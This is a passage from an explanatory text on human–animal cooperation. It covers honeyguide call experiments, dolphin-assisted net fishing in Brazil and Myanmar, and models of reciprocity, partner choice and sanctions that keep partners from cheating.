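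Neither prediction held. Peak volume dropped somewhat faster in Mozambique, where the vegetation is denser, but this was true of all three kinds of sound. The Hadza whistle faded least at both sites, yet it attracted the fewest birds in Mozambique. Knowing how far each recording carried also did not help the researchers predict when a bird would come.

That leaves learning as the best of the three explanations, but the playbacks alone don't rule out that honeyguides in each region evolved an inborn preference for the local call. Spottiswoode and Wood think this unlikely because honeyguides across Africa show no obvious genetic divergence, which suggests that they interbreed too widely for such local differences to evolve. Their argument is reasonable but indirect, and the experiments did not follow any bird as it learned. Why Evolution Is True suggests testing this more directly by raising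 chicks by hand and seeing which calls they answer before they have met other honeyguides.

### The weaker result in Mozambique

A man shouting his name attracted a guide on half the walks in Mozambique but only about a quarter of those in Tanzania. In Mozambique, the evidence that the Yao call works better than the shout (73.1% to 50%) is much weaker than the evidence that it works better than the whistle. Spottiswoode and Wood had planned to compare the local call with the two other sounds together, and that comparison showed a clear difference (p = 0.004). When they later compared it with the shout alone, the p-value was 0.097, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. For the whistle, it was 0.001. Most of the evidence for a local preference in Mozambique therefore comes from the birds' weak response to the whistle.

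The researchers offer two possible reasons. Shouted names sound more like the Yao call than whistles do, so the birds may respond to them as a poor version of it. Alternatively, a human voice may be a fairly good cue in Niassa, where most people are probably interested in honey. In the Kidero Hills, the Hadza share the land with Datoga herders, who trade for honey instead of hunting it, so a bird that followed every voice would often waste its time. The researchers did not design the study to test either idea.

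It is therefore uncertain how much better the trill and grunt attracts honeyguides in Niassa than a human voice alone. The 2016 experiment in the same reserve found a bigger difference, with the control sounds attracting a guide only about a third of the time. Each study had only about two dozen walks per sound, so a few birds more or less could explain the disagreement. The evidence that honeyguides distinguish the local call from other human sounds is strongest in Tanzania.

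### Why a local call persists

Honey hunters told Spottiswoode and Wood that they learn the call from their fathers or other elders, and that they all keep to it because they would find less honey with a different one. The researchers explain this with a coordination game like the earlier one with trills and whistles, except that neither call is better than the other. If the hunter's call matches the one the bird answers, each partner gets *M*, the benefit of working together. If it doesn't, each gets *L*, the smaller return from foraging alone. The values of *M* and *L* may differ between hunters and birds, as long as *M* is greater than *L* for both. A single hunter or bird that abandons the common call gets *L* instead of *M*, so either call is evolutionarily stable once it is common. Because the two calls are equally good, birds would benefit from switching to a new call only if more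 than half of the hunters used it.

In the experiments, honeyguides also answered the foreign call on about a quarter of the walks, so a hunter who breaks with the local custom would lose some of the benefit of cooperation but not all of it. To estimate how much, Spottiswoode and Wood combined their response rates with earlier figures from Wood, Pontzer and colleagues, in *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions*. Hadza men found 3.3 nests an hour with a honeyguide's help and 0.5 without it. The expected yields in the Hadza region are:

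- Hadza whistle: 0.81 × 3.3 + 0.19 × 0.5 ≈ 2.8 nests an hour
- Yao trill and grunt: 0.24 × 3.3 + 0.76 × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 nests an hour

A Hadza man who switched to the Yao call would therefore find fewer than half as many nests. The same calculation also gives about 1.2 for a man who shouts his name, so the Yao call would be no more useful to a Hadza man than shouting.

These figures are rough because the calculation treats a search as either guided throughout or not guided at all, and ignores the time a hunter spends calling before a bird arrives. The benefit of a honeyguide also seems to vary a good deal. With one, Boran hunters find nests 2.8 times as fast, and Hadza hunters 6.6 times as fast. Counting nests understates what a hunter would lose, though, because Wood and colleagues found more honey in the nests that honeyguides led people to. There are no matching figures for what a bird loses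 by answering the wrong call, so the case for stability on the birds' side rests on the model.

### Why the Hadza whistle and the Yao trill

The coordination game explains why a group keeps its call but not why it has that particular call, since any sound would work if everyone used it. Spottiswoode and Wood suspect that the choice is not always arbitrary. Hadza men carry bows when they look for honey and quietly stalk any game they come across, so a call that sounds human could scare off their prey. Some said in interviews that they whistle to "sound like birds". Yao honey hunters don't hunt mammals on these trips. They worry more about running into elephants, buffalo and lions, which a loud human sound may help to drive away.

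A second model turns the Hadza hunters' problem into a formula for the food energy a hunter obtains per hour. In simpler letters than the original, it is:

*E* = *hH*(1 + *gC*) + *mS*(1 − *dC*)

Here *h* and *m* are the shares of time that the hunter spends on honey and on mammals, and *H* and *S* are the hourly returns from each before the call has any effect. *C* is how conspicuous the call is. The number *g* measures how much a more conspicuous call helps with honey, by attracting more honeyguides, and *d* measures how much it harms the hunting, by scaring off prey. Making the call more conspicuous pays when the extra honey is worth more than the lost meat:

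*hHg* > *mSd*

For the Yao, *m* is zero, so there is no meat to lose and a more conspicuous call is always worth using. If hunters divide their time equally between honey and mammals and the call's two effects are equally strong, it is worth using only when honey brings in more energy than mammals do. If mammals bring in twice as much energy per hour as honey and hunters spend twice as much time on them, the inequality becomes *g* > 4*d*. A call that raised the returns from honey by 50% would be worth using only if it cut the returns from hunting by less than 12.5%.

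The model shows that the trade-off could shape the calls, but there is little evidence yet that it did. The study did not measure how mammals react to either sound. The Hadza whistle may also escape the trade-off. Spottiswoode and Wood assume that a call which attracts more honeyguides also frightens more game, yet the whistle carried farther than the Yao call and attracted a honeyguide on four walks in five. If antelopes also hear the whistle as a bird, Hadza hunters lose very little by using it. Its range could even be the main reason they use it, since honeyguides are probably sparser in the Kidero Hills than in Niassa.

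A call chosen for a practical reason can still fit the coordination game, because the call can outlast that reason. If the Hadza stopped hunting mammals, a man who gave up whistling on his own would still find less honey. Hunting habits probably can't explain all the variety in calls, because University of Cape Town's *Study shows humans use local dialects to communicate with honeyguides* (2026) reports that calls differ even between neighbouring, mostly Yao villages within Niassa.

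## Timing between dolphins and fishers

Fishers at Laguna have to throw their nets within seconds of a dolphin's movement, at fish they cannot see, and a late throw rarely catches anything. Honey hunters and honeyguides have much more time. A hunter can call again if no bird answers, and a guiding bird waits for people who fall behind.

### From the drive to the net

Laguna's main fishing beach is about 100 metres long and lies beside the canal that joins a lagoon to the Atlantic. Mullet migrate through in autumn and winter, but the water is so murky that a person can see at most a metre into it. The fishers stand waist-deep in a line, hold their nets at chest height and wait.

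Simoes-Lopes, Fabian and Menegheti (1998), in *Dolphin interactions with the mullet artisanal fishing on southern Brazil*, describe the sequence from 880 hours of observation at Laguna and 144 at Tramandaí. Dolphins roll in the water to bunch the fish near the bank. One or more then charge the line of fishers, stop about four metres short and surface for a moment. A dolphin may arch its back, slap the water with its head or tail, or show little more than its dorsal fin. It then dives, and one or several fishers cast. The nets fall between the dolphin and the fishers and break up the school. Mullet are safer in a tight school because a predator finds it hard to single out one fish in a moving mass. Once the school scatters, dolphins waiting near the bottom with open mouths can catch the fish that escape the nets.

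These movements look different from surfacing to breathe. Simoes-Lopes and colleagues call them ritualized, meaning that their fixed, repeated form makes them hard to mistake. That is a reason to think they are signals, but not proof. It would help to know whether the same dolphins move the same way when they drive fish against a bank with no fishers.

### Matched and mismatched interactions

For a long time, people could watch this only from the surface. Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023), in *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, also recorded it underwater and from the air, over 44 days in 2018 and 2019. A sonar camera made images of the fish from their echoes. Drones filmed the dolphins and the nets, underwater microphones picked up the dolphins' clicks, and GPS wristbands tracked the fishers. Observers on the beach recorded casts and catches for 267 hours.

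Cantor and colleagues found that dolphins drew fishers to the site regardless of how many mullet were likely to be there. The wristbands showed fishers hurrying into the water as dolphins arrived. There were also more dolphins and more fishers when conditions favoured mullet, so they may turn up together partly because both go where the fish are.

The researchers sorted 2,805 interactions into four outcomes.

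| Outcome | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched cue and cast | A dolphin gave a cue and fishers cast promptly and near it | 45.8% |
| Cast without a cue | Fishers cast although no dolphin had given a cue | 33.9% |
| Misread cue | A dolphin gave a cue, but fishers cast too late or too far away | 11.7% |
| Cue without a cast | A dolphin gave a cue and nobody cast | 8.6% |

Dolphins gave a cue in about two-thirds of the interactions. Fishers responded well to 69% of those cues, misread 18% and did not respond to 13%. They also threw their nets without a cue in a third of interactions. This is surprising because Simoes-Lopes and colleagues had reported that fishers don't cast when a dolphin comes close without one of its displays. Their study left out tourists and casual fishers, which may explain part of the difference.

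In matched interactions, fishers cast 7.8 seconds after the cue on average, and the net was about 12 metres from the dolphin. After misread cues, the averages were 21.4 seconds and 21.5 metres. These gaps exist partly because the researchers counted a cue as misread when the cast was late or far off. The catches are a better test of whether timing matters. Of the 433 interactions in which fishers caught any mullet, 74% were matched, and these produced 86% of all 4,955 mullet. Fishers caught about 13 mullet per successful matched interaction and about 6 in each of the other successful interactions.

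Good timing may not explain all of that difference. The sonar showed mullet gathering at the bank in matched interactions but not in the others, even when a dolphin had given a cue. Some drives probably bring in more fish than others, and experienced fishers may respond faster to the good ones. If so, some catches that followed late casts would have been small partly because the drive brought in few fish.

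In *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability*, Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues (2026) examined whether an abundance of fish could explain the catches. They used a machine-learning model to count the mullet in each image from 14 days of sonar recordings made in 2018. For each hour, they compared the number of mullet in the water, the amount of matched fishing and the catch. Both fish numbers and matched fishing were associated with larger catches, but the effect of matched fishing was 2.44 times as large. The dolphins came mainly on the rising tide and were no more numerous in the hours with the most mullet.

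This is good evidence that the catches don't just reflect hours when fish were plentiful. It doesn't settle whether the timing of each cast or the quality of each drive matters more, because hourly counts don't measure how many fish a dolphin had pushed against the bank when it dived. The model also didn't adjust for the number of nets thrown, so hours with more matched interactions may simply have had more casts. As in the earlier study, 86% of the mullet came from matched interactions, but the recordings come from the same beach and one of the same years, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

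Dolphins may also need to coordinate with each other. McGarvey, Daura-Jorge and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of dolphin group coordination on cooperative foraging with humans*, tracked groups of dolphins by drone. Fishers were more likely to catch mullet when the dolphins approached the fish along different paths but kept the timing of their dives consistent. Approaching from several sides may leave the fish fewer ways out, but the study did not establish the reason.

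### What the fishers gain

The odds that a cast caught any mullet were 17 times as high with dolphins present as without them. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if a fisher without dolphins caught mullet on 1 cast in 100 (odds of 1 to 99), the odds with dolphins would be 17 to 99, or about 15 successful casts in 100.

The figure of 17 is too uncertain to rely on. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.65 to 304, so the data fit anything from roughly a fourfold to a three-hundredfold increase in the odds. The interval is probably so wide because fishers caught so little without dolphins. In the invented example, one more lucky throw by the lone fisher would double the odds without dolphins and halve the ratio. Still, even the bottom of the interval is far above 1, so there is little doubt that fishers do better with dolphins.

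The estimate for the number of fish is less extreme. Fishers caught 3.75 times as many mullet with dolphins present (interval 1.35 to 13.8). Both estimates come from 751 casts and account for fishing effort and the likely number of mullet in the area.

Earlier records from Laguna support this. Simoes-Lopes and colleagues compared catches there with and without dolphins month by month. The catch for a given number of casts was clearly higher with dolphins in 12 of 23 months, and it was not clearly lower in any month. The advantage was greatest when mullet were plentiful. Fish caught with dolphins were also larger. Most were between 21 and 30 centimetres long, while most fish caught without dolphins were under 10 centimetres.

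Most casts still catch nothing. For *Physiological synchrony among human fishers during collective hunting with wild dolphins* (2025), Brandl, Valle-Pereira and colleagues fitted 24 fishers at the same beach with heart sensors in 2023 and 2024. They analysed 665 minutes in which someone cast a net, and a fisher in the monitored group caught something in only 43 of them. Places along the bank are limited, so a fisher who catches fish with a dolphin's help has to give up the spot if others are waiting.

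### What the dolphins gain

Nobody has counted the fish that dolphins catch with and without people. The 2023 study measured only the fishers' catch, although *Cooperation between dolphins and humans*, the Max Planck Society's press release about it, states that synchronized fishing leads both sides to catch more fish. Machado and colleagues, who include all three of the study's researchers, still call the evidence for the dolphins' benefit indirect.

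Most of that evidence comes from sound. A dolphin finds prey by clicking and listening for the echoes, and as it closes in, the clicks run together into a *terminal buzz*. Cantor and colleagues found that after matched casts, dolphins made many more buzzes, buzzed earlier and stayed under longer than after any kind of mismatch.

| Type of interaction | Average time until buzzing | Average length of dive |
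|---|---|---|
| Matched, fishers caught fish | 12 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Matched, fishers caught nothing | 21 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Mismatched | 29 seconds | 78 seconds |

A net takes about 20 seconds to sink and close after it hits the water, so in successful matched interactions, dolphins were typically already homing in on fish while the net was sinking. These averages describe only a tendency, because the times varied widely within each group.

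A buzz shows that a dolphin is trying to catch something, but not that it succeeds. Attempts and successes are easy to confuse. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales* reports that dolphins are nearly three times more likely to succeed when they forage in synchrony, while Machado and colleagues describe the same finding as dolphins being almost three times more likely to hunt actively.

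The number of mullet at the bank could explain this evidence too. Dolphins may have gathered more mullet in matched interactions, in which case they would buzz more and dive for longer even if the nets did not help them. Asking fishers to hold back their nets after randomly chosen cues would separate the effect of the nets from that of the number of fish. The cues that fishers ignored in 2018 and 2019 cannot separate them, because fishers may not have ignored those cues at random.

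More direct evidence comes from the sonar, which recorded dolphins pulling trapped mullet out of the nets. In interviews, 61% of experienced fishers reported feeling dolphins take a fish or two, and 98% believed that dolphins benefit from matched interactions. The dolphins' choices also suggest that they benefit. According to Simoes-Lopes and colleagues, the dolphins always start the interaction. They usually pick beaches where fishers are standing, although they could drive fish against an empty bank instead. They sometimes raise their heads above the water before they approach, apparently to see where the people are.

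Working close to nets carries some danger for dolphins. In the 1998 study, two calves got caught in nets during these hunts, and the fishers freed them at once.

### Do cooperative dolphins live longer because they cooperate?

Only some of Laguna's 50 to 60 dolphins work with fishers. Cantor and colleagues identified individual dolphins by their fin marks in 12 years of photographs, then compared the survival of 44 that cooperated often or occasionally with that of 21 that did not. Survival was about 13% higher among the cooperative dolphins. For example, if 97 of 100 cooperative dolphins survived a given period, about 86 of 100 of the others would.

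Cooperative dolphins probably survive better mainly because they encounter fewer nets, rather than because they get extra food. They stay near the fishing beaches, while the others roam the whole lagoon, where people set illegal trammel nets, walls of mesh in which dolphins can drown. Of 12 dead dolphins that washed ashore between 2016 and 2018, six were entangled. The researchers estimate that non-cooperative dolphins were 3.3 times as likely to die from entanglement, but this estimate is imprecise because it is based on so few deaths.

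A difference in survival between the two groups does not prove that cooperation keeps dolphins alive, because nobody assigned the dolphins to their groups. Dolphins that already lived near the canal may have had more chances to start working with fishers, and they would have avoided the illegal nets whether or not they cooperated. Strong, healthy dolphins might live longer and win the best places to hunt. In either case, cooperative dolphins would outlive the others even if cooperation made no difference.

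In an earlier analysis of the same population, *The influence of cooperative foraging with fishermen …*, Bezamat, Simões-Lopes and colleagues (2018) found a much smaller effect. They estimated adult survival at about 95% and found that it depended only weakly on how often a dolphin interacted with fishers. They accounted for sex and for how widely each dolphin ranged. Accounting for range removes one alternative explanation, but it may also remove some of the benefit. If dolphins stay near the beach because fishing with people benefits them, then cooperation protects them by keeping their range small, and comparing only dolphins with similar ranges would hide that protection.

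The two results are therefore compatible. Dolphins that live close to the fishing beach probably survive better, but it remains unclear to what extent cooperation keeps them there. It would help to follow dolphins that start cooperating as adults and see whether their ranges shrink and their risk falls, although those dolphins would also have chosen to switch.

It is also unclear whether cooperation affects calf survival. Bezamat, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *Reproductive parameters and factors influencing calf survival …*, followed the calves of nine cooperative and 15 non-cooperative females, too few to tell.

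### A prompt that soon loses its value

In the signalling games described earlier, the receiver succeeds by choosing the right act, however long that takes. A fisher at Laguna can understand a cue correctly and still miss the fish by being too slow, because the dolphins gather them only temporarily. When the cast matches the cue, the fisher reacts in about 8 seconds on average and the net takes another 20 to sink, so it closes about 28 seconds after the cue. When the fisher misreads the cue, the average is about 41 seconds. A fisher who has just cast also can't respond to the next cue until they have retrieved the net.

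Where the fishers cast matters as much as when. At Laguna, the location of a dolphin's dive shows them where to throw, so the dolphins may not need a code like the one in the invented example, where each movement, a roll or a slap, stood for a distance. This may be why several different movements can all prompt a cast. The arched back is the most common movement at Laguna, while head slaps are almost as frequent at Tramandaí, and fishers in both places know when to cast.

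Each side also puts in more effort when the other does its part. Fishers enter the water and cast more often when dolphins arrive, and dolphins hunt more intensively after a well-placed cast than after a bad cast or no cast. If nets do make the fish easier to catch, the dolphin finds out whether each attempt worked within a minute or two, much sooner than a honeyguide does.

Fishers don't seem to need a shared state of excitement to coordinate, and watching the dolphins may be enough. Brandl and colleagues expected a dolphin's cue to synchronize the fishers' heart rhythms, but found no measurable effect.

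### Fishers who call the dolphins

Fishers on the Ayeyarwady River in Myanmar call the dolphins, whereas fishers at Laguna wait for them to come. Tun's *Castnet Fishing with the Help of Irrawaddy Dolphin, Orcaella brevirostris, In Myanmar* describes the practice from observation and interviews in three villages. At the time, 51 fishers and about 21 dolphins took part along a 74-kilometre stretch of the river.

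Two fishers share a boat, one to row and one to throw the net. When they see dolphins, they follow them and tap the side of the boat with a wooden pin. Some dolphins swim on, but others turn back, herd fish against the bank and drive them towards the boat with a sweep of the tail. This sweep is the signal to throw the net. The table lists the main signals and the meanings Tun assigns to them.

| Made by | Signal | Meaning |
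|---|---|---|
| Fishers | Tapping the boat with a wooden pin | Come and help |
| Fishers | Chopping the water with the edge of a paddle | Not ready to throw yet; show where you are |
| Fishers | Scraping the water with the paddle | Hold off and move along with the boat |
| Dolphins | Turning back | They have heard the call |
| Dolphins | Slapping the surface with the tail | Herding fish; get ready |
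| Dolphins | Waving the half-submerged tail | Throw the net |
| Dolphins | A strong or weak wave | Throw; many or large fish, or small fish that are hard to control |

If these meanings are right, the fishers can ask the dolphins to delay the drive until the boat is in position, whereas those at Laguna have to be ready whenever a dolphin dives. The dolphins' warning slap also gives the person with the net time to prepare. When several boats are fishing, the fishers throw their nets in turn so that one net doesn't scatter the fish meant for the next.

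Fishers' calls are well documented. In *Rogue 'Electro-Fishing' Puts River Dolphins at Risk in Myanmar*, Holland (2015) reports watching a fisher tap his canoe and make a high, throaty purr, after which a dolphin raised a flipper. But nobody in these accounts played the dolphins different sounds to see which ones they answer, as researchers did with honeyguides. A dolphin that turns back may be responding to the call or may have been turning anyway, and a weak tail wave could just be what a dolphin does when it has few fish to push. Tun writes that nobody had scientifically studied underwater sound in the fishery.

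The benefit to fishers is better established. Smith, Tun and colleagues (2009), in *Catch composition and conservation management …*, analysed 776 casts at one fishing ground. Casts made with dolphins caught about twice as much as casts without them in 2006 and three times as much in 2007, whether measured by number, weight or value. Most of the difference came from having fewer empty nets. About 70% of casts without dolphins caught nothing in each year, compared with 14% of casts with dolphins in 2006 and 32% in 2007.

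## What keeps partners from cheating

Signals and timing help a hunt succeed, but they don't determine who gets the food. A hunter can keep the wax as well as the honey, and a honeyguide can let another bird do the guiding and then feed at the same harvest. Four mechanisms can make such cheating rare or harmless: by-product benefits, reciprocity, partner choice and sanctions. They require very different mental abilities, and some work without any mind at all. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Sachs et al., 2004), a review that classifies the explanations, also lists help between relatives, but that can't explain why a bird helps a person.

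### Gains that nobody has to repay

Dolphins drive mullet against the bank to feed themselves, and fishers cast their nets where the dolphins dive because it helps them catch more fish. Each side gets a by-product benefit, meaning that it gains from what the other does in its own interest. Neither makes a sacrifice that it could withhold, so the partners don't need to recognise each other, remember past hunts or judge whether the other has been fair.

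The whalers at Twofold Bay gave up little by leaving the whale's tongue to the orcas, because they were after the oil.

By-product benefits last only while each side helps the other by pursuing its own interest. *The ecology and evolution of cues and signals in animal interspecies cooperation* (Dunkley, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes partners who pursue the same reward from partners who trade different things, such as food for protection. It predicts more exploitation in trades, and therefore signals that protect the signaller as well as coordinate the work. Honey hunters and honeyguides fall between the two types, because both want the nest open but the hunter then controls what the bird gets.

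### How often partners have to meet

Robert Trivers argued in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) that selection can favour costly help to a non-relative if the recipient tends to return it and cheaters lose later help. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton worked out in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981) how likely two players must be to meet again for this to succeed.

In a simple exchange, each partner can give up an amount *c* in each round to give the other a larger benefit *b*. After each round, the same two meet again with probability *w*. A reciprocator follows a rule called *tit for tat*, in which it helps in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round.

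Two reciprocators each gain *b* − *c* per round. They always play the first round, reach the second with probability *w* and the third with probability *w*², so each expects a total of

(*b* − *c*)(1 + *w* + *w*² + …) = (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*).

A partner who always cheats gets *b* from a reciprocator in the first round, pays nothing, and gets nothing afterwards. Reciprocating is at least as good as cheating when

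(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives *b* − *c* ≥ *b* − *wb*, which simplifies to

*w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

If helping gives the receiver 3 units of benefit and takes 1 unit from the giver, the chance of another round has to be at least one in three to keep partners from cheating.

| Chance of another round (*w*) | Average number of rounds | Total for a reciprocator | Total for a cheat |
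|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

A cheat who alternates between taking and helping does no better than a reciprocator under the same condition. With other payoffs, alternating can be harder to deter than constant cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always cheats does worse than a reciprocator once *w* exceeds 1/2, but one who alternates does worse only once *w* exceeds 2/3.

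Reciprocity may not appear even if partners meet often enough. A lone reciprocator among cheats loses *c* in the first round and gets nothing back, so universal cheating is stable too. Tit for tat is also not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense used here, because partners who help unconditionally do just as well among reciprocators. These unconditional helpers can become more common by chance, and cheats can then exploit them.

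The algebra is the same for any kind of player, so it applies equally to AI agents in repeated games. But players must be able to recognise who cheated them, or they will treat a returning cheat as a newcomer and help it. They must also remember what happened at the last meeting until the next one.

Axelrod and Hamilton pointed out that an animal doesn't need to tell individuals apart if it has only one partner or always meets a given partner at the same place. It also doesn't need to understand what its behaviour achieves. *Social interdependencies* (2026) makes this point about the bonds between animals that regularly help each other. It finds these bonds in small, stable groups whose members know one another, whereas a honey hunter and a honeyguide don't live in such a group.

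### Leaving a bad partner or making it pay

James Bull and William Rice (1991), in *Distinguishing mechanisms for the evolution of co-operation*, distinguished partner choice from repeated exchange between two fixed partners. An animal that can choose needs alternatives and some way to tell good partners from bad ones, either before it commits or early enough to leave, but it doesn't need to meet the same partner twice.

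Partners can use detailed information to choose whom to work with. Dunkley and colleagues report that fishers in Brazil prefer dolphins with a record of successful hunts and recognise them by their body marks and behaviour. But choosing by broad category is often enough, and it is easier for animals whose senses differ. Honeyguides may choose this way, using honey-hunting calls to pick out people who are likely to open a nest.

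Impostors can exploit an animal that identifies its partners by a broad category. Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish (their "clients"), have a blue body and a dark stripe that clients recognise. Some blennies look much the same but bite clients instead of cleaning them. Dunkley and colleagues report that cleaner wrasse get fewer visits when such an impostor is nearby.

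Partner choice can also weaken cooperation, because a person who can easily replace a partner has less reason to care how that partner fares. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (2025) reports experiments in which people who could choose partners helped more when others could see it and less when nobody could.

A sanction goes further than leaving because it imposes a loss on a partner who gives too little. To impose one, a party must be able to detect poor service and cut off or take away something the partner needs. An experiment on soybeans showed that this does not require the ability to think.

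#### Soybeans and their root bacteria

Bacteria called rhizobia live in swellings, or nodules, on soybean roots. The plant feeds them, and they turn nitrogen from the air into a form it can use. Converting nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to grow. Several strains often share a plant, so one that supplied no nitrogen could live off the plant while the others kept it healthy.

Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, made cooperative bacteria behave like cheats by replacing the nitrogen around the roots with argon, an inert gas, while keeping the oxygen. The bacteria were a normal strain, but they had almost no nitrogen to fix. The researchers did this to whole root systems, half of a root system and single nodules, and compared the bacteria with others in ordinary air.

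At all three scales, the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that could. The comparisons within a plant are the strongest evidence that the plant responds to what each part supplies, because a general shortage of nitrogen would have affected both halves of the roots. Less oxygen also reached the unproductive nodules, so the plant probably penalizes the bacteria by cutting off oxygen, which they need to live. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself.

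#### Cleaner fish and their clients

Cleaner wrasse are tempted to cheat because they prefer their clients' protective mucus to the parasites. A client jolts when a cleaner bites it. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter reported in *Asymmetric cheating opportunities and partner control in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2002) that clients living near a single cleaner then tend to chase it, which is a sanction. Clients that range over several cleaners' territories tend to leave for another cleaner, which is partner choice.

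*Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism* (Bshary and Grutter, 2005) tested whether these responses change a cleaner's behaviour, using plastic plates in place of clients. Each plate held fish flakes and prawn, and the cleaners strongly preferred the prawn. When a cleaner ate prawn, the researchers used a lever either to make the plate chase it or to pull the plate away. They did neither when it ate flakes. After six learning trials, the cleaners had shifted significantly towards eating flakes.

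The plates responded consistently, which a real client may not, but using them isolated the cause. Neither side needs complex thinking for this. The client has to notice a bite and react at once, and the cleaner has to learn that biting interrupts its meal.

A cleaner fish that bites one client may lose others that are watching. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), Bshary and Grutter let clients see one cleaner feeding cooperatively but gave them no information about another. The clients spent more time near the one they had seen cooperate. Cleaners also learned to feed more cooperatively when their access to a second plate depended on how they fed from the first.

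### Wax that hunters leave and wax they burn

A honeyguide leads a hunter to honey before it gets any wax in return. If the hunter then withholds the wax, the bird cannot take the honey back, so it can respond only by behaving differently next time.

The condition for reciprocity still applies to the hunter. Let *c* be the value of the wax to the hunter, *b* the value of being led to another nest by the same bird, and *w* the chance of meeting that bird again. If the bird guides only hunters who have left it wax, leaving wax is worthwhile when *w* is at least *c*/*b*. Hunters mainly want honey, so *c* is probably small. If being led to a nest were worth twenty times as much as the wax, a one-in-twenty chance of meeting the bird again would be enough. The assumption about the bird is more doubtful, because nobody has shown that honeyguides refuse to guide individual hunters who have cheated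 them.

Hunters differ a great deal in what they leave. The Yao set wax out on purpose. All 77 hunters in Eswatini who used honeyguides told Nhlabatsi and colleagues that they leave a reward, nearly always comb containing bee larvae. They could give several reasons:

- 43 wanted the bird to guide them again.
- 35 wanted to return its help.
- 25 wanted to give it wax that it couldn't reach alone.
- 23 wanted to avoid being led to a dangerous animal.

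Four of the 77 hunters admitted that they had sometimes hidden wax. One did so to punish a bird for guiding badly, one to make it lead him to another nest, and two for fun. The hunters approve of rewarding the birds, so their own accounts may overstate how reliably people do it.

Hadza hunters try to keep honeyguides hungry. A 2014 study by Wood and colleagues, which measured how much the birds help the hunters, found that the Hadza don't actively repay them. Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate* reports that the hunters bury or burn much of the wax, and gives the team's estimate that hunts with honeyguides supply 8 to 10% of the Hadza diet. In an email that LAist published, Wood called the relationship a mixture of "mutualism and manipulation".

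Honeyguides still cooperate with the Hadza, as their strong response to the Hadza whistle in the playback experiment shows. If they reciprocated strictly, they should have stopped.

These studies don't show whether keeping birds hungry makes them guide more, because none tested it by feeding some birds and not others. Hunger might make a bird more eager to guide in the short term, but a long run of unrewarded hunts might teach it to stop.

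Hunters also can't easily leave a honeyguide with nothing. Lloyd-Jones (2024), in *Cooperation, ecology and behaviour in the honeyguide-human mutualism*, notes that smoke and an opened tree probably give the bird access to scraps whether or not anyone means to reward it. This may explain why the partnership survives among people who burn wax, although it would help to know how much the birds get from those harvests.

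Even generous hunters often give a honeyguide no reward. Yao hunters give no wax if they decide not to harvest a bees' nest, perhaps because the tree is too big, the wood is too hard or there seems to be too little honey. A honeyguide that stopped guiding a hunter after one unrewarded trip would lose many good partners.

### The belief that honeyguides punish

Many honey hunters believe that honeyguides punish people who cheat them. When Nhlabatsi and colleagues asked 77 hunters in Eswatini what would happen if they left no wax for the bird, 61 expected it to retaliate. Ten said it would refuse to lead them to bees, and 57 said it would lead people to something harmful, usually a snake. Some thought the victim might be someone other than the hunter who left no wax.

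The idea is old and widespread, but not universal. *To Bees or Not to Bees* found 20 published references, from nine countries, to honeyguides leading people to animals other than bees. Only five included a local explanation, which was punishment in four cases and a friendly warning in one. All 21 Yao hunters asked said they reward honeyguides so that the birds will keep leading them to bees and warn them of dangerous animals.

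To test whether honeyguides punish people who don't reward them, the researchers compared the four hunts in Niassa that had ended at snakes or a dead bushbaby with seven that had ended at bees. Each of the 11 hunts followed at least two others within 1.5 kilometres during the previous week. If honeyguides punish, the hunts that ended at other animals should have followed more unrewarded hunts than those that ended at bees.

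The researchers found no significant link between earlier rewards and where a hunt ended (p = 0.32), but the test was weak. Hunters had harvested, and so rewarded the birds, on an average of 31% of the earlier hunts nearby when a hunt ended at other animals, and 57% when it ended at bees. Punishment would produce a difference in this direction, but with 11 hunts it could easily be chance. The researchers also didn't know whether the same birds were involved, and on the unrewarded hunts people had left a nest alone rather than taking the honey and hiding the wax.

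The individual cases don't settle whether honeyguides punish people either. One bird led hunters to a python a few minutes after they declined to harvest a nest it had shown them. This looks like punishment, but the bird guided them to bees again afterwards. Another case, in which a bird led people to a dead bushbaby, is harder to explain as punishment because the animal couldn't hurt them.

The stronger argument against punishment is that a honeyguide would have to recognise the cheat, meet that person again and make them behave better in future. Each hunter in Niassa ranges over more than 812 square kilometres and deals with many birds, so repeat meetings are probably rare. A bird would also spend its own time leading a cheat to a snake, but other honeyguides would get most of the benefit if the hunter reformed. This makes the researchers' explanation, a lapse in the bird's memory, more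 plausible.

Cram and colleagues point out in their survey that a hunter who fears being led to a snake as punishment will leave wax for the honeyguide, whether or not any honeyguide has ever punished anyone. A few chance encounters with animals could sustain this belief. Of the 77 hunters in Eswatini, 30 said that a honeyguide had led them to some other animal, and 27 of those thought it had done so on purpose. Two hunters suspected that adults frighten young boys with the story to make sure they reward the bird, which would mean that people are enforcing the reward themselves.

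### Competition for the wax

Other honeyguides, as well as hunters, can deprive a guiding bird of its reward. The guide's call, the chopping and the smoke all reveal the harvest, so honeyguides that guided no one can come for the wax. If they did as well as the guide, guiding would be a waste of effort.

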